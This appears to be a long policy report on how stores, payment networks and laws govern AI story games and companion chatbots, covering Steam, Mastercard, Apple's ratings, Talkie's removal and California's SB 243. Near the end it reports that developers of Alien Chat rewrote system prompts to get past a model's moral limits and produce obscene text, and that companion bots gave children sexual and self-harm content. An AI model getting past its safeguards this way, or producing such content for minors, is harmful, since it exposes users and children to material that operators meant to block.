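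It isn't clear how far the ban reaches. In Valve's FAQ, the question refers to adult-only sexual "games" that use live-generated AI, but the answer refers to such content appearing "during gameplay". The difference matters for AI Dungeon, which is on Steam and allows explicit scenes on its Mature setting. A general adventure that a player steers into a sex scene may be acceptable if the ban covers only games made for sexual content, but the scene breaks the rule if the ban covers the text itself. A studio planning a romance would be safer assuming the stricter reading, because Valve decides which one applies.

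The question about guardrails also fits some games better than others. Most of the dark content in AI Roguelite, a role-playing game that generates its places, monsters and items, is likely to be combat, which is legal. In AI2U, a character run by a language model is obsessed with the player and holds them captive. A filter that blocked every threat and possessive remark would remove the plot, so that game needs safeguards that distinguish menacing romance from sexual coercion.

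### What a review can find

Before a game goes on sale, Valve runs it and checks its store page, which takes one to five days. Harper (2026) reports in *Valve Forces Steam Devs To Play Their Own Games* that since November, someone must run the game through Steam for at least five minutes before Valve will review it. This should catch games that don't start, but it reveals little about what a model will write. If a player takes ten turns in five minutes and one turn in 1,000 is unsuitable (both figures are invented), the chance of seeing an unsuitable turn is about 1%.

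Valve therefore has to rely heavily on the developer's description and on players' reports. Its staff may not be able to reproduce a reported passage, because the model may write something else the next time. A player with a grudge could also prompt a game to write something illegal and then report it. A studio that logged every story could show what the player had typed, but it would hold the kind of private archive that angered AI Dungeon's players in 2021.

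### The campaign of 2025

The dispute over payments began with *No Mercy*, a game about rape and incest. Its developers withdrew it from Steam in April 2025 under pressure from users, the media and British lawmakers. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls, wanted Valve to remove similar games. Its supporters emailed Valve's leadership without result.

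On 26 May the group turned to the payment companies. *Hundreds of Rape and Incest Games Removed from Steam*, by NCOSE, an American group that joined the campaign, counts 1,067 emails to those companies, but these also achieved nothing. On 11 July Collective Shout published an open letter asking PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and three other firms to stop handling payments for platforms that host games about rape, incest or child sexual abuse. Valve changed its rules four days later, according to 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago*.

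Under the new clause, Valve defers to internet network providers as well as payment companies. The clause covers "certain kinds of adult only content" without specifying which kinds. Valve told 404 Media that it was withdrawing some games from sale to avoid losing its payment methods. It notified the developers and offered them credit towards submitting another game. The credit was probably worth about $100, which is Valve's fee per submission.

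Valve did not publish a count of the games it withdrew. PC Gamer journalist Ted Litchfield found 456 entries marked "removed" or "retired" after 15 July in a public database of Steam games. Most of the offending games appeared twice, and the list also included demos, add-ons and unrelated games, so the number of games withdrawn must be well below 456.

Collective Shout's own figure of almost 500 is the number of games tagged with rape or incest, not the number removed. Players assign these tags, sometimes as a joke. The group didn't tell 404 Media whether it had played the games, and the only one it would name was *No Mercy*. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many games promoted sexual violence, though *No Mercy* shows that the complaint had some basis.

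### Why itch.io went further

On 23 July, itch.io, a small store where anyone can publish a game, hid all its adult content from search and browsing. Notebookcheck puts the number of hidden titles at over 20,000, or about 1% of the store's more than two million pages. People who already owned the games could still download them.

Itch.io hid all its NSFW pages from search and only then began checking them, so a tender romance with one explicit scene disappeared along with games about rape. *Update on NSFW content* (2025) gives the store's reasons. Its staff had never reviewed most of the pages and didn't trust creators' tags to be accurate. They also said that such a small company had little ability to "push back" against its payment partners. Valve could pick out particular games because it approves every page before it appears.

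Some developers reported that itch.io had frozen their earnings, according to GamesMarket. The company replied that it had no interest in withholding anyone's money and was trying to protect its ability to pay creators.

Itch.io restored free adult games to search about a week later. According to Engadget's *Itch.io starts reindexing free NSFW content*, creators had to tick a "no payments" box to get their games back. Ticking it also made any individually priced files free. According to Notebookcheck, Stripe, one of the store's two main payment processors, said it would not support "content designed for sexual gratification" but hoped to support adult content in the future. Itch.io said it would bring back paid games slowly and look for other processors.

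Valve's clause was still in force in March 2026. Two months later, Valve's *Steam Direct* page listed its rules without the clause, but Valve had probably not updated that copy.

### How a card network's rule reaches a game

When a player pays by Mastercard, the store sends the payment to a processor. The processor works with an acquirer, a bank that collects card payments for merchants. Mastercard's network connects that bank with the player's bank. Mastercard enforces its rules against the acquirer, which must make sure its merchants follow them. The merchant is usually the store, so the studio is one step further from Mastercard.

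Rule 5.12.7 of Mastercard (2025) forbids any transaction that is illegal or that, in Mastercard's "sole discretion", may damage its goodwill or reflect badly on its brand, so a product that is legal everywhere can still break the rule. Its examples include material that is "patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value", such as images of non-consensual sex, and anything else that Mastercard considers unacceptable.

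Mastercard can charge the acquirer $200,000 for each offending merchant. If the acquirer can prove that the violation began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice, it may pay $2,500 a day instead, which comes to $200,000 at 80 days. Mastercard can also order an audit at the acquirer's expense and put the merchant on a list of offenders.

These penalties give a bank good reason to be stricter than Mastercard. Suppose, using invented figures, that a game sells $50,000 worth of copies a year and the bank keeps 0.2%, or $100. The bank would lose money on average by accepting the game if the yearly chance of a $200,000 penalty were above one in 2,000. The daily charge is also a reason to remove a game quickly rather than review it carefully.

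Mastercard denied any part in the removals. Its *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) states that the company had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game platforms, and that it allows "all lawful purchases". Valve, however, told Kotaku (2025) that processors had rejected its policy of selling games that are legal to distribute, and had cited Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

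Both companies may be telling the truth about who spoke to whom. If processors enforced the rule because they feared the penalties, Mastercard would not have to evaluate any games itself. But Mastercard's claim that it allows all lawful purchases doesn't match its rules, which allow it to refuse lawful ones.

### Why a studio can't easily appeal

A studio removed from Steam can complain to Valve, but Valve may be unable to help even if it agrees with the studio. Valve says that it asked to talk to Mastercard, but that Mastercard dealt only with the payment processors and their banks. A studio with three employees is unlikely to get a conversation with Mastercard if a store as large as Steam couldn't.

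The studio may also not know what to argue. Mastercard publishes its rules, but Valve didn't answer when 404 Media asked where developers could find the details of the standards they had to meet. The exception for serious artistic value is little help, because Mastercard decides which works qualify. A novelist can submit a finished book as evidence, while a story game's studio can submit only the design and some sample sessions, and a critic can always produce a worse session.

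American politics has since moved somewhat against such refusals. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) describes an August 2025 executive order that forbids financial institutions to deny services because of a customer's political beliefs, religious beliefs or involvement in a lawful industry. Selling adult fiction is generally lawful in the United States, so the protection for lawful industries might help a game studio.

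In March 2026 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, sent PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard letters warning them about such refusals. But the letters concern political and religious views, according to *FTC Issues "Debanking" Warning Letters to Payment Industry* (Phillips, Hardy and colleagues, 2026). A studio that lost its card payments over explicit scenes would struggle to rely on them.

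### Who should decide what a store sells

Collective Shout's campaigns manager, Caitlin Roper, told TweakTown that losing access to rape games on popular platforms is "a minor inconvenience, not a violation of a person's rights". She also argued that payment companies are free to choose what they support. The group had written to Valve first and received no reply, so its supporters could reasonably conclude that only a company with power over Valve would get a response.

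Mastercard's case rests on its brand and the law. A card network that handled payments for illegal sexual material could face prosecution and bad publicity, so it has good reason to demand controls from merchants. This justifies strict rules against illegal content, but it is a much weaker justification for open-ended power over legal fiction, because most stores can't do without Mastercard and customers who dislike its choices have few other networks to turn to.

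The International Game Developers Association partly agrees with the campaigners. In a statement that GamesMarket printed in full, it rejects games that promote or fetishise sexual violence and doesn't object to stores having rules against them. But it criticises enforcement that also removed legal, consensual games, often without a warning, an explanation or any way to appeal. It adds that queer and transgender developers may be disproportionately affected.

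The association has the better argument about procedure. Valve could have removed *No Mercy* and similar games under its existing ban on content that is patently offensive or meant to shock, and given developers a reason they could dispute. Searching for themes by tag, as Collective Shout did, can't separate a game that celebrates rape from one in which a survivor describes it.

Payment companies face public pressure from both sides. Opponents of the removals flooded the companies' call centres, and a petition passed 200,000 signatures. Kotaku suggested that the calls may have made the companies reconsider, since itch.io restored its free games within days. But those games involved no payments, so the processors had little reason to object to them.

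### What happened to AI story games

The best-documented effects on AI products concern images rather than stories. Before the Steam dispute, 404 Media reported that payment processors had forced Civitai and a similar site, Tensor.Art, to remove some adult content. In their coverage of the July removals, neither 404 Media nor Kotaku named a game that generates its text during play. Valve had barred sexually explicit content generated during play 18 months earlier, so Steam probably had few such games for the payment companies to object to.

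Any story game marked as adult on itch.io must have disappeared from search along with the site's other adult content, whether a model or a person wrote its text. The number of these games and their losses are unknown.

Further effects have to be inferred. A studio that reads Rule 5.12.7 may set its filters more strictly than Valve asks, because a single screenshot of a rape scene could lead to a complaint even if the player spent an hour getting the model to produce it. The studio may also drop romance, since a model that never writes flirtation is easier to defend than one that has to stop at the right moment.

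Delisting could also cost a studio more if its game is an AI story game than if it is scripted. Valve lets studios cover a model's running costs through the game's price, small in-game purchases, a subscription or a one-time add-on, but players must pay by a method that Steam supports. Suppose a studio includes the running costs in the price and keeps a hypothetical $10 from each sale. A player who uses 400,000 tokens an evening would cost it about 29 cents at the median price on OpenRouter, so the $10 would last about 34 evenings. If Valve withdrew the game, sales would stop, but existing owners could keep playing and the studio would keep paying for every turn. It would then have to find the money elsewhere or switch off a game that people had already bought.

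## Age ratings, Apple's 18+ rule and the removal of Talkie

Apple and Google require an age rating before they list a phone game, and the developer usually gets one by filling in a form. On 16 November 2026 Apple added a question about virtual companions to its form. An app whose companion offers sexual or romantic content now gets an 18+ rating, even if a person wrote all of the companion's lines. In the same month Apple removed Talkie, a companion app from the Chinese company MiniMax, although it was already rated 18+.

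### Who decides the rating

ESRB's raters watch a video of each boxed game. Like ESRB, PEGI, which rates games for most of Europe, starts with a questionnaire, and its examiners check the game before they confirm its rating. Few phone games are checked this closely because there are too many of them.

ESRB, PEGI and other boards therefore set up the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) for downloads. A developer answers one questionnaire, and software converts the answers into a rating for each region under the local board's standards. Google Play uses this system, so the same game can have different ratings in two countries. In the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, a report on apps that make fake nude images, a Google spokesman says that IARC, not Google, sets the ratings. Apple calculates its own rating from a separate questionnaire.

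The rating boards' rules on user-made content fit generated text poorly. ESRB and IARC add a "Users Interact" notice to games in which players may see unfiltered content from other people, but the notice doesn't raise the age rating. In its code of conduct, PEGI expects publishers to keep online play free of illegal and obscene material. Both rules suit AI Dungeon's published scenarios, which other players write, but not a love scene that a model writes for one person playing alone, because no other user is involved. The developer has to count that scene as part of the game and guess how often it will occur.

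Under a separate Apple rule, apps that carry work by outside creators must have a way to restrict by age any work that exceeds the app's rating, according to Open Terms Archive's *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software*. A story game could therefore include a few player-made scenarios that exceed its rating, as long as it keeps younger players away from them.

### Apple's scale of 2025

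In July 2025 Apple replaced its 12+ and 17+ ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+, and kept 4+ and 9+. MacRumors (2025) reported that Apple first converted every existing app's rating using the answers its developer had already given. If a developer had understated the flirting in an app, that error carried over to the new scale. Apple then required all developers to answer a longer questionnaire by 31 January 2026 and blocked updates from those who didn't. PocketGamer.biz notes that developers can set a higher age than Apple assigns.

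According to 9to5Mac, Apple also told developers to consider every feature, "including AI assistants and chatbot functionality", when judging how often sensitive content appears. From then on, studios had to count character dialogue written by a model.

Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* shows how much depends on the word "frequent", and how much the result varies by country:

| What the app contains | Most countries | Brazil | South Korea | Vietnam |
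|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent fantasy violence | 13+ | A12 | 12+ | 12+ |
| Infrequent sexual content, not explicit | 13+ | A12 | 12+ | 12+ |
| Frequent mature or suggestive themes | 16+ | A18 | 12+ | 16+ |
| Frequent realistic violence | 18+ | A18 | 19+ | 18+ |
| Frequent sexual content, not explicit | 18+ | A18 | 19+ | 18+ |
| A virtual companion with sexual or romantic content | 18+ | A18 | 19+ | 18+ |

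Apple doesn't publish apps with graphic sexual content or prolonged graphic violence at any age rating. It might therefore reject a game for a long battlefield amputation scene that Steam would allow.

Some of Apple's definitions produce odd results for fiction. Apple lists "mild romantic intimacy" as an example of sexual content, next to implied sex. Under a literal reading, a novel with a kiss in every chapter has frequent sexual content and belongs at 18+. Apple probably doesn't intend that, since it defines the category as depictions of sexual behavior, but the developer has to choose an answer. War and moral dilemmas count as mature themes, so a fantasy game that keeps asking the player whom to save could be rated 16+, even if its fantasy violence alone would only make it 13+.

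Apple gives no number that separates "infrequent" from "frequent". An editor can count the love scenes in a branching novel, but in a game with free typing, the amount of flirting can range from none to constant, depending on the player.

### Ani

The weakness of a frequency test was already clear in July 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI added a character called Ani to its Grok app. Ani was an animated young woman who flirted with users and wore less once they had talked to her enough. The App Store rated Grok 12+ at the time, and child-safety campaigners complained.

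Apple's old 12+ rating allowed infrequent or mild sexual content, while frequent or intense sexual content required 17+. Grok is a general assistant that people also ask about homework and the news, so its developer could argue that sexual content was rare. Suppose that 2% of Grok's conversations were with Ani and half of those were sexual (both figures are invented). Only 1% of all conversations would then be sexual, but the share would be 50% for a 12-year-old who talked only to Ani.

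Apple announced its new scale the same month, though it must already have been preparing the change. The scale wouldn't have solved the problem, because Apple still asked how often sexual content appeared in the app as a whole.

### The companion rule of November 2026

Under Apple's next change, the rating no longer depended on how often the content appeared. Levytam (2026) reported the change on 3 November in *Apple to Require 18+ Ratings for Dating Apps and Romantic Virtual Companions*. The new category, "Dating and Relationships", covers apps that introduce real people to each other and apps with "a virtual companion that engages a user in sexual or romantic content". Developers answer yes or no, and those who answer yes must rate their app at least 18+. Under this rule, Ani alone would require Grok to be rated at least 18+, even if hardly anyone used her.

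According to the developer-news page that carries Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, developers have had to answer the question since 16 November whenever they update an app or change their questionnaire. Other developers have until 12 January 2027, so some romantic companion apps may keep a lower rating until then. The notice mentions no penalty for missing the deadline. In Brazil, a developer who disagrees with the rating can ask the Ministry of Justice for a lower one, but the notice mentions no such appeal elsewhere.

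The rule applies to the whole app. Apple lets developers declare that they switch off social media for users under 13, but it offers no equivalent declaration for studios that switch off romance for minors. A studio with a reliable age check and a chaste version for teenagers would still have to accept an 18+ rating or publish the chaste version as a separate app.

Another gap is that devices with operating systems earlier than version 26 still show the old age ratings, and Apple's list for them doesn't include the companion category. A companion app whose romantic content goes no further than holding hands might show a much lower rating on an older phone, and children are often given older phones.

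### Three invented games

The examples in Apple's definition extend the category to any "persistent character, avatar, or conversational companion" that has romantic exchanges with the user, "whether scripted or generated". That wording is clear in some cases but not all, as three invented games show.

| Game | Likely rating | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| *The Lighthouse*, a scripted romance with one kiss | 13+ or 18+ | Whether a character in a novel is a companion |
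| *Goblin Road*, a fantasy game with one generated love interest | 18+ | Whether a subplot is enough |
| *Sam*, an AI companion who can be a friend or a partner | 18+ | None, while the partner setting exists |

In *The Lighthouse*, the reader picks from a menu and courts Ines, a lighthouse keeper. Ines appears throughout the story, and being scripted doesn't exempt her from Apple's 18+ rule. But the rule applies only if she engages "the user". She arguably does if the text says "Ines takes your hand". If the reader instead steers a heroine called Clara, and Ines takes Clara's hand, the romance is between two characters. Changing "your" to "Clara's" throughout might therefore lower the rating by five years without changing the plot.

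Novels with frequent sex scenes were already 18+, so the new category mostly affects chaste romances, including those meant for teenagers. Epic, by contrast, seems to allow a scripted date in Fortnite. Apple's rule makes more sense if the worry is attachment, since a reader can also fall for a well-written scripted character, though less so for a short novel with an ending.

*Goblin Road* has 40 hours of fighting and an apprentice called Corin, whom the player may court. If the courtship takes five minutes, it's about 0.2% of the game. Under a frequency test, a chaste courtship of that length could hardly raise the rating above 13+. But the companion category has no minimum, and Corin is a persistent character who has romantic exchanges with the player, so a literal reading gives 18+. The studio could argue that an apprentice in a story about goblins isn't a companion in the ordinary sense.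 Apple hasn't explained whether the word "companion" in the heading limits the longer list of examples. A studio that wants teenage customers would be safer giving Corin a romance with another character instead of the player.

Apple's rule is harder to apply if nobody designed Corin as a love interest. Players will try to charm him anyway, and Ubisoft's prototype character flirted just because her description mentioned her looks. If Apple counts everything players can talk a character into, almost every game with free typing should declare a romantic companion. If it counts only what the studio intended, a company could sell a romantic companion as a friend and leave users to discover the romance. The most workable reading would require the declaration when romance is common in the studio's own tests and players' reports.

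Sam clearly falls within the category as long as users can choose the partner setting. If that setting were removed and filters reliably stopped flirting, he would fall outside it, even if a lonely 13-year-old came to depend on him as a friend.

### AI Dungeon on Apple's scale

AI Dungeon shows what happens when one app contains everything from fairy tales to erotica. Latitude rates each published scenario, while Apple rates the app once. Applying Apple's definitions to each of Latitude's four tiers gives roughly this:

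| Latitude's rating | Romance it allows | Closest rating on Apple's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | A first dance, a fairy-tale kiss | 13+ at most, if a kiss counts as mild intimacy |
| Teen | Dating and flirting | 13+ or 16+, but 18+ if a lasting character courts the player |
| Mature | Implied sex | 13+ if rare, 18+ if frequent |
| Unrated | Explicit sex between adults | Barred, if prose counts as graphic content |

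An app's strongest content determines its rating, so Latitude's whole app needs an 18+ rating. This disadvantages its teenage players, because parental controls can then block the entire app, including the fairy tales.

The bottom row is more serious. Apple also uses the word "Unrated", but for apps it won't publish. Its definition of graphic content includes "detailed depictions of sexual activity", which prose can provide as well as pictures can. However, most of Apple's examples are visual, such as full-frontal nudity, and it mentions "erotic or sensual dialog" only in the milder category. This could suggest that explicit prose is acceptable at 18+, and iPhone users can already buy explicit novels. AI Dungeon's presence in app stores suggests tolerance but doesn't amount to permission. Apple's treatment of Talkie, where the complaints concerned chat messages, makes it riskier to rely on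 that tolerance.

Apple could also object to a change after approval. In autumn 2026 it tightened its rule against hidden features and apps that change their behavior after review. The rule targets deliberate deception, such as an app that starts making fake nudes once Apple has approved it. A studio hasn't hidden anything if its vendor updates a model and the love scenes become more explicit, but it would find that harder to argue if it loosened its own filter the day after approval.

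### What the investigation of Talkie found

MiniMax launched Talkie in 2023. Users talk by text or voice, often romantically, with characters that they or other users have created. The app had about 11 million monthly users in October 2026, according to the Reuters story *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026), published in The Express Tribune. Talkie and Xingye, its Chinese version, brought in over 60% of MiniMax's income in 2024. MiniMax has since turned towards business customers and no longer publishes that figure.

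Australians had already received warnings about Talkie. The Australian Psychological Society's *APS in Herald Sun* reproduces a newspaper report of exchanges on the app that included self-harm and a role-play of a teacher sexually abusing a student. SUBSUP, the MiniMax subsidiary in Singapore that runs Talkie, didn't answer the newspaper's questions. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, had sent legal notices to four AI platforms the previous October, but not to Talkie. The commissioner also warns in a guide for parents that anyone can create a chatbot on Talkie and that young people could find unsuitable ones.

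On 25 November 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, published a joint investigation in which parents in Australia and the United States said they had found sexual and verbally abusive conversations between their children and Talkie's characters. Average use of Talkie and Xingye was more than 70 minutes a day, according to company documents cited in Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026).

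Such accounts show that the app failed some children, but not how many. Prokerala writes that thousands of children have reportedly used Talkie, a figure that is probably far too low. Just under 10% of Character.AI's American accounts belonged to declared minors, and the same share of Talkie's users would be about a million people. The comparison is rough, because Talkie's 18+ label may have kept some minors away or given others a reason to lie about their age.

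MiniMax's sign-up rules excluded only children under 14 or under 16, depending on the country, and the company took users' word for their age. A 16-year-old could therefore open an account without breaking the rules, even though Apple listed the app for adults. The rating mostly helped parents who had set up controls on a child's phone.

The ABC reported that Apple removed Talkie after reporters asked Apple for comment, and that Apple gave sexual content as the reason. Apple confirmed that the removal was worldwide, which Sorace (2026) also reports in *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*. The new companion rule alone can't explain the removal, because it requires an 18+ rating and Talkie already had one. An 18+ rating evidently doesn't protect an app if Apple decides that its sexual content goes too far or reaches children.

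The removal did little to protect children who already used Talkie. *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that copies on their iPhones kept working and the website stayed open. MiniMax could presumably still improve the characters' behavior from its own servers, but the removal did not directly require it to.

### When Apple removed it, and what Google's rating was

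Reports of the removal date differ by about a week. The Reuters story of 26 November says "this week", and AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026) gives Wednesday, presumably 25 November. But Faisal cites a tracking service, CompanionHunt, which found that Talkie disappeared between 17 and 18 November from all 51 national App Stores where it was sold.

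The earlier date is more likely. CompanionHunt recorded particular days, while the other reports may have used the day the news came out. Apple also acted after reporters contacted it and before they published, which normally leaves a gap of some days. The 18th was also a Wednesday, so AppleInsider may have had the right weekday but the wrong week. The date isn't certain, though, because only one small outlet has published the tracking data.

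An app's disappearance from a store doesn't always mean it was banned. Talkie had disappeared from Apple's American store once before, for unspecified "technical reasons", according to Chen's *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store*. This time Apple confirmed that it had removed the app, and gave a reason.

Reuters and Prokerala both report that Talkie was also rated 18+ on Google Play. Kowalski (2026), in *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store*, reports that the American listing was still rated Teen, for ages 13 and up, on 28 November. Both may be right, because IARC gives each region its own rating. The American labels for older audiences, which come from ESRB, are Mature 17+ and Adults Only 18+, so a plain "18+" on Google Play probably came from a listing outside the United States. If so, the lower rating would have applied to a large share of Talkie's users, because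 the United States was among the countries where it was most popular.

### What Google did

According to Kowalski, Google was still offering Talkie on 28 November, ten days after the app had apparently left Apple's store. Users had downloaded it from Google Play more than 50 million times. A Google spokesman, discussing other apps, told the Tech Transparency Project that Google investigates violations when people report them and that IARC sets the ratings. IARC's role explains how an app like Talkie could be rated Teen, but Google can remove an app whatever its rating.

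Both stores rely heavily on outsiders to find such apps. After the Tech Transparency Project and Bloomberg News sent Apple a list of apps connected with fake nudes, Apple removed 15 and Google removed seven. An earlier Tech Transparency Project report led each company to remove more than two dozen, while some other apps received higher age ratings. Apple says it kept out more than 150,000 apps with safety problems in 2025, so its reviewers do find many themselves. But they see only a few polite conversations when they review a new companion app, while a parent may see months of conversations.

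In 2026 Google took down *Doki Doki Literature Club*, an American game from 2017 that uses no AI. The developer wrote all of it in advance. It looks like a cheerful school romance but turns into psychological horror, with scenes of suicide and self-harm, and it carries a warning that it isn't suitable for children.

A game with a fixed script can still be removed, but its developer can cut the scene Google objects to or add a warning. MiniMax could delete the characters that reporters named, but users would create others. It would be strange for a store to treat the scripted game more severely just because its scenes are easier to identify. *Doki Doki Literature Club* can upset a vulnerable teenager, but it can't adapt to that teenager or keep them talking for 70 minutes every day.

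### Laws that make stores pass on a user's age

A rating is of limited use if the app doesn't know who is using it. Several American states have passed laws that make the app store supply that information. Utah was the first, in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed within months. Under these laws, the store works in roughly this order:

1. It establishes the age group of everyone who opens an account: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult.
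2. It links each minor's account to a parent's.
3. It asks the parent to approve each download or purchase.
4. It tells the app which age group the user belongs to and whether the parent agreed.

California's version, signed in October 2025, is less strict. The person who sets up a device enters the user's age, and the operating system passes an age group to any app that requests it. The law doesn't require an identity document or a parent's approval for each download. Apple already has a tool of this kind, the Declared Age Range API, which gives an app an age range instead of a date of birth.

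The Texas law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a federal judge blocked it on free-speech grounds a week earlier, comparing it to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door. Texas appealed. Utah's legislature had set 6 May 2026 as the start date for the stores' main duties, Louisiana's had set 1 July 2026, and California's law, as signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Courts can suspend or revive such laws within days, so a studio needs to check the current status of each state's law when it releases a game.

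An age signal could tell Latitude or MiniMax that a player is 14 without the company collecting a selfie or guessing from the conversation. Under California's law, a developer who receives a signal counts as knowing the user's age, so a company in MiniMax's position could no longer use the birthday a child had typed as an excuse.

The objections are also substantial. A store must find out everyone's age, even if they are adults who only want a weather app, and it must give information about children to many developers who have no use for it. The judge's comparison with bookshops is fair for a store full of ordinary apps, but weaker for romantic companion apps, since a state could require age checks for those alone.

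The store's age signal also describes the account, not the person holding the phone. Suppose that 100,000 minors want to play an adult story game and 10% of them use a parent's account (both figures are invented). The signal would stop 90,000 and let 10,000 through. If the studio also ran software that identified 90% of minors from their behavior, only 1,000 would get through, provided the two checks failed independently. The failures would probably be linked, because a parent's account has years of adult activity, which such software treats as evidence of age.

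Players who don't use an app store, including most of NovelAI's, get no store age check. California's law would still put an age signal on the device, but mainly for downloaded apps. A teenager whose phone blocks an 18+ companion app can often open the same service in a browser, where the company may ask only for a date of birth.

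## How the law separates a game character from a companion: California and China

Laws on companion chatbots can apply to both app-store and browser services. California's law, in force since January 2026, exempts some video-game characters. China's rules, in force since July 2026, don't mention games. Chinese courts have also sent developers of erotic chatbots to prison.

### California's definition and its exemption for games

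The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by having humanlike features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that a chatbot's purpose doesn't decide whether it meets the definition. A studio can therefore create a companion chatbot without meaning to.

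A bot in a video game falls outside the definition if it meets four conditions:

1. It is a feature of a video game, which the law defines broadly as an interactive game on an electronic device with a screen.
2. It gives only replies related to the game.
3. It cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct.
4. It cannot keep up a conversation on any other topic unrelated to the game.

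Romance isn't on California's list of forbidden topics. The law uses a federal definition of "sexually explicit conduct", which covers intercourse and similar acts but not flirting or a kiss. A character can therefore court the player and stay exempt, though the same courtship might earn the game an 18+ rating from Apple.

The word "cannot" is a problem for any character that runs on a language model, because the model can discuss almost anything unless something stops it. Under a literal reading, a game would lose the exemption as soon as one player got the character to discuss depression. A court might accept good filters, but the law doesn't specify how reliable they must be.

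The third condition also fits serious fiction badly. A soldier in a war game who describes his nightmares is discussing mental health, even though the nightmares are part of the story. A studio could argue that the phrase "other topics unrelated to the video game" implies that the forbidden topics are off limits only when they are also unrelated to the game, but a cautious studio wouldn't rely on that argument.

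### A shopkeeper, a sweetheart and a countess

Marta, an invented shopkeeper in a fantasy game, sells rope and lamp oil and steers every conversation back to her stock, so she is exempt from the rules for companions. If a player tells her that they want to die, she can't discuss it without risking that exemption, but the studio shouldn't ignore it either. The studio could display a crisis line in a separate notice, outside the conversation. In Fortnite, Epic has the character direct the player to help, which is kind but might count as discussing self-harm.

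Corin, the apprentice whom players can court in the invented game *Goblin Road*, would be exempt if he talked only about goblins and the two characters' future together. If he asked how the player's exam went and brought it up again a week later, he would fail the second and fourth conditions. The law would then apply only if he also met the definition of a companion, but an affectionate character who remembers the player's life fits that definition well. Gizellda, Epic's sample fortune-teller, would be easier to defend because her session clears after each round.

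Vesna is a vampire countess in a game for adults. She talks only about her castle and her plans for the player, but she will describe sex in detail, so she fails the third condition. AI Dungeon's narrator also fails it when a player chooses the Mature setting, though Latitude could argue that a narrator who voices a whole cast isn't a system that sustains a relationship with the player. The exemption seems to have been written for minor characters in larger games, and it suits games made almost entirely of generated text much less well.

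Vesna is still legal without the exemption. Under SB 243, an adult may talk to her about anything, as long as the studio carries out an operator's duties.

### What an operator must do, and who can sue

An operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California, so a studio in Warsaw can be one. It must:

- tell users that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person would take it for a human
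- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users in crisis to a hotline
- warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors
- from July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its protocols and the number of referrals

If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must take reasonable measures against sexual visual material and statements that directly tell the minor to engage in sexual conduct. This duty is narrower than Tech Policy Press's description of it as keeping sexually explicit material away from minors. If Vesna wrote a sex scene for a 15-year-old, without pictures and without urging the player to do anything, this clause wouldn't clearly apply. Other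 laws might, since SB 243 leaves them in place. The California Senate Judiciary Committee has considered a 2026 bill, SB 300, that would tighten the rule.

These extra duties depend on what the operator knows about a player's age, which gives studios a reason not to ask. California's law on age signals from devices should weaken that reason from January 2027.

Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue. They can ask for a court order, their lawyer's fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. If a studio failed to show a 15-year-old one break reminder on each of 20 long evenings, and a court treated each failure as a violation, the player could claim $20,000. But the player would have to show that the missing reminders caused an injury, which could be difficult.

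New York's companion law, as enacted in 2025, has no separate exemption for games. Marta should still fall outside the law, because it covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship with the user.

### Whether California's law is too weak

California passed SB 243 after lawsuits and news reports about teenagers who had died by suicide after confiding in chatbots. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments exempted video games and smart speakers and replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters as a result. The campaign groups Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction backed a stricter bill instead.

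California's AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because it might have amounted to banning children from using conversational bots, DLA Piper (2025) reports. His concern was reasonable, because users can foreseeably get almost any language model to produce something harmful, so few companies could have met the test. SB 243 also depends on what a chatbot is capable of, but a studio whose character fails that law's test only has to add notices and a crisis protocol.

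Critics can fairly object that notices do little about attachment. Replika's users knew that their companions were software and grieved for them anyway. Under SB 243, a 14-year-old could carry on a romance with Corin for months, with a reminder every three hours that he isn't real. Supporters can answer that the crisis protocol addresses the most serious danger without letting the state decide which relationships people may have. That answer is good for adults but much less convincing for a 14-year-old.

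The duties are light enough that a studio with a serious story about grief could accept them, which should ease any worry among story writers that studios will make their characters avoid sad subjects to stay exempt.

### The Alien Chat convictions

In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai found two developers of the companion app Alien Chat guilty of producing obscene materials for profit. One received four years in prison and the other 18 months. The Yangtse Evening Post (2026) summarises the court's findings. From May 2023, the developers and others connected the app to a foreign language model. They wrote and revised its system prompts to overcome the model's moral limits, so that it could keep producing obscene text. They released the app that June and promoted it by ranking popular characters and rewarding their creators.

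Alien Chat had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan, or roughly $500,000. Police detained the developers in April 2024 after a user reported the app, and the service closed.

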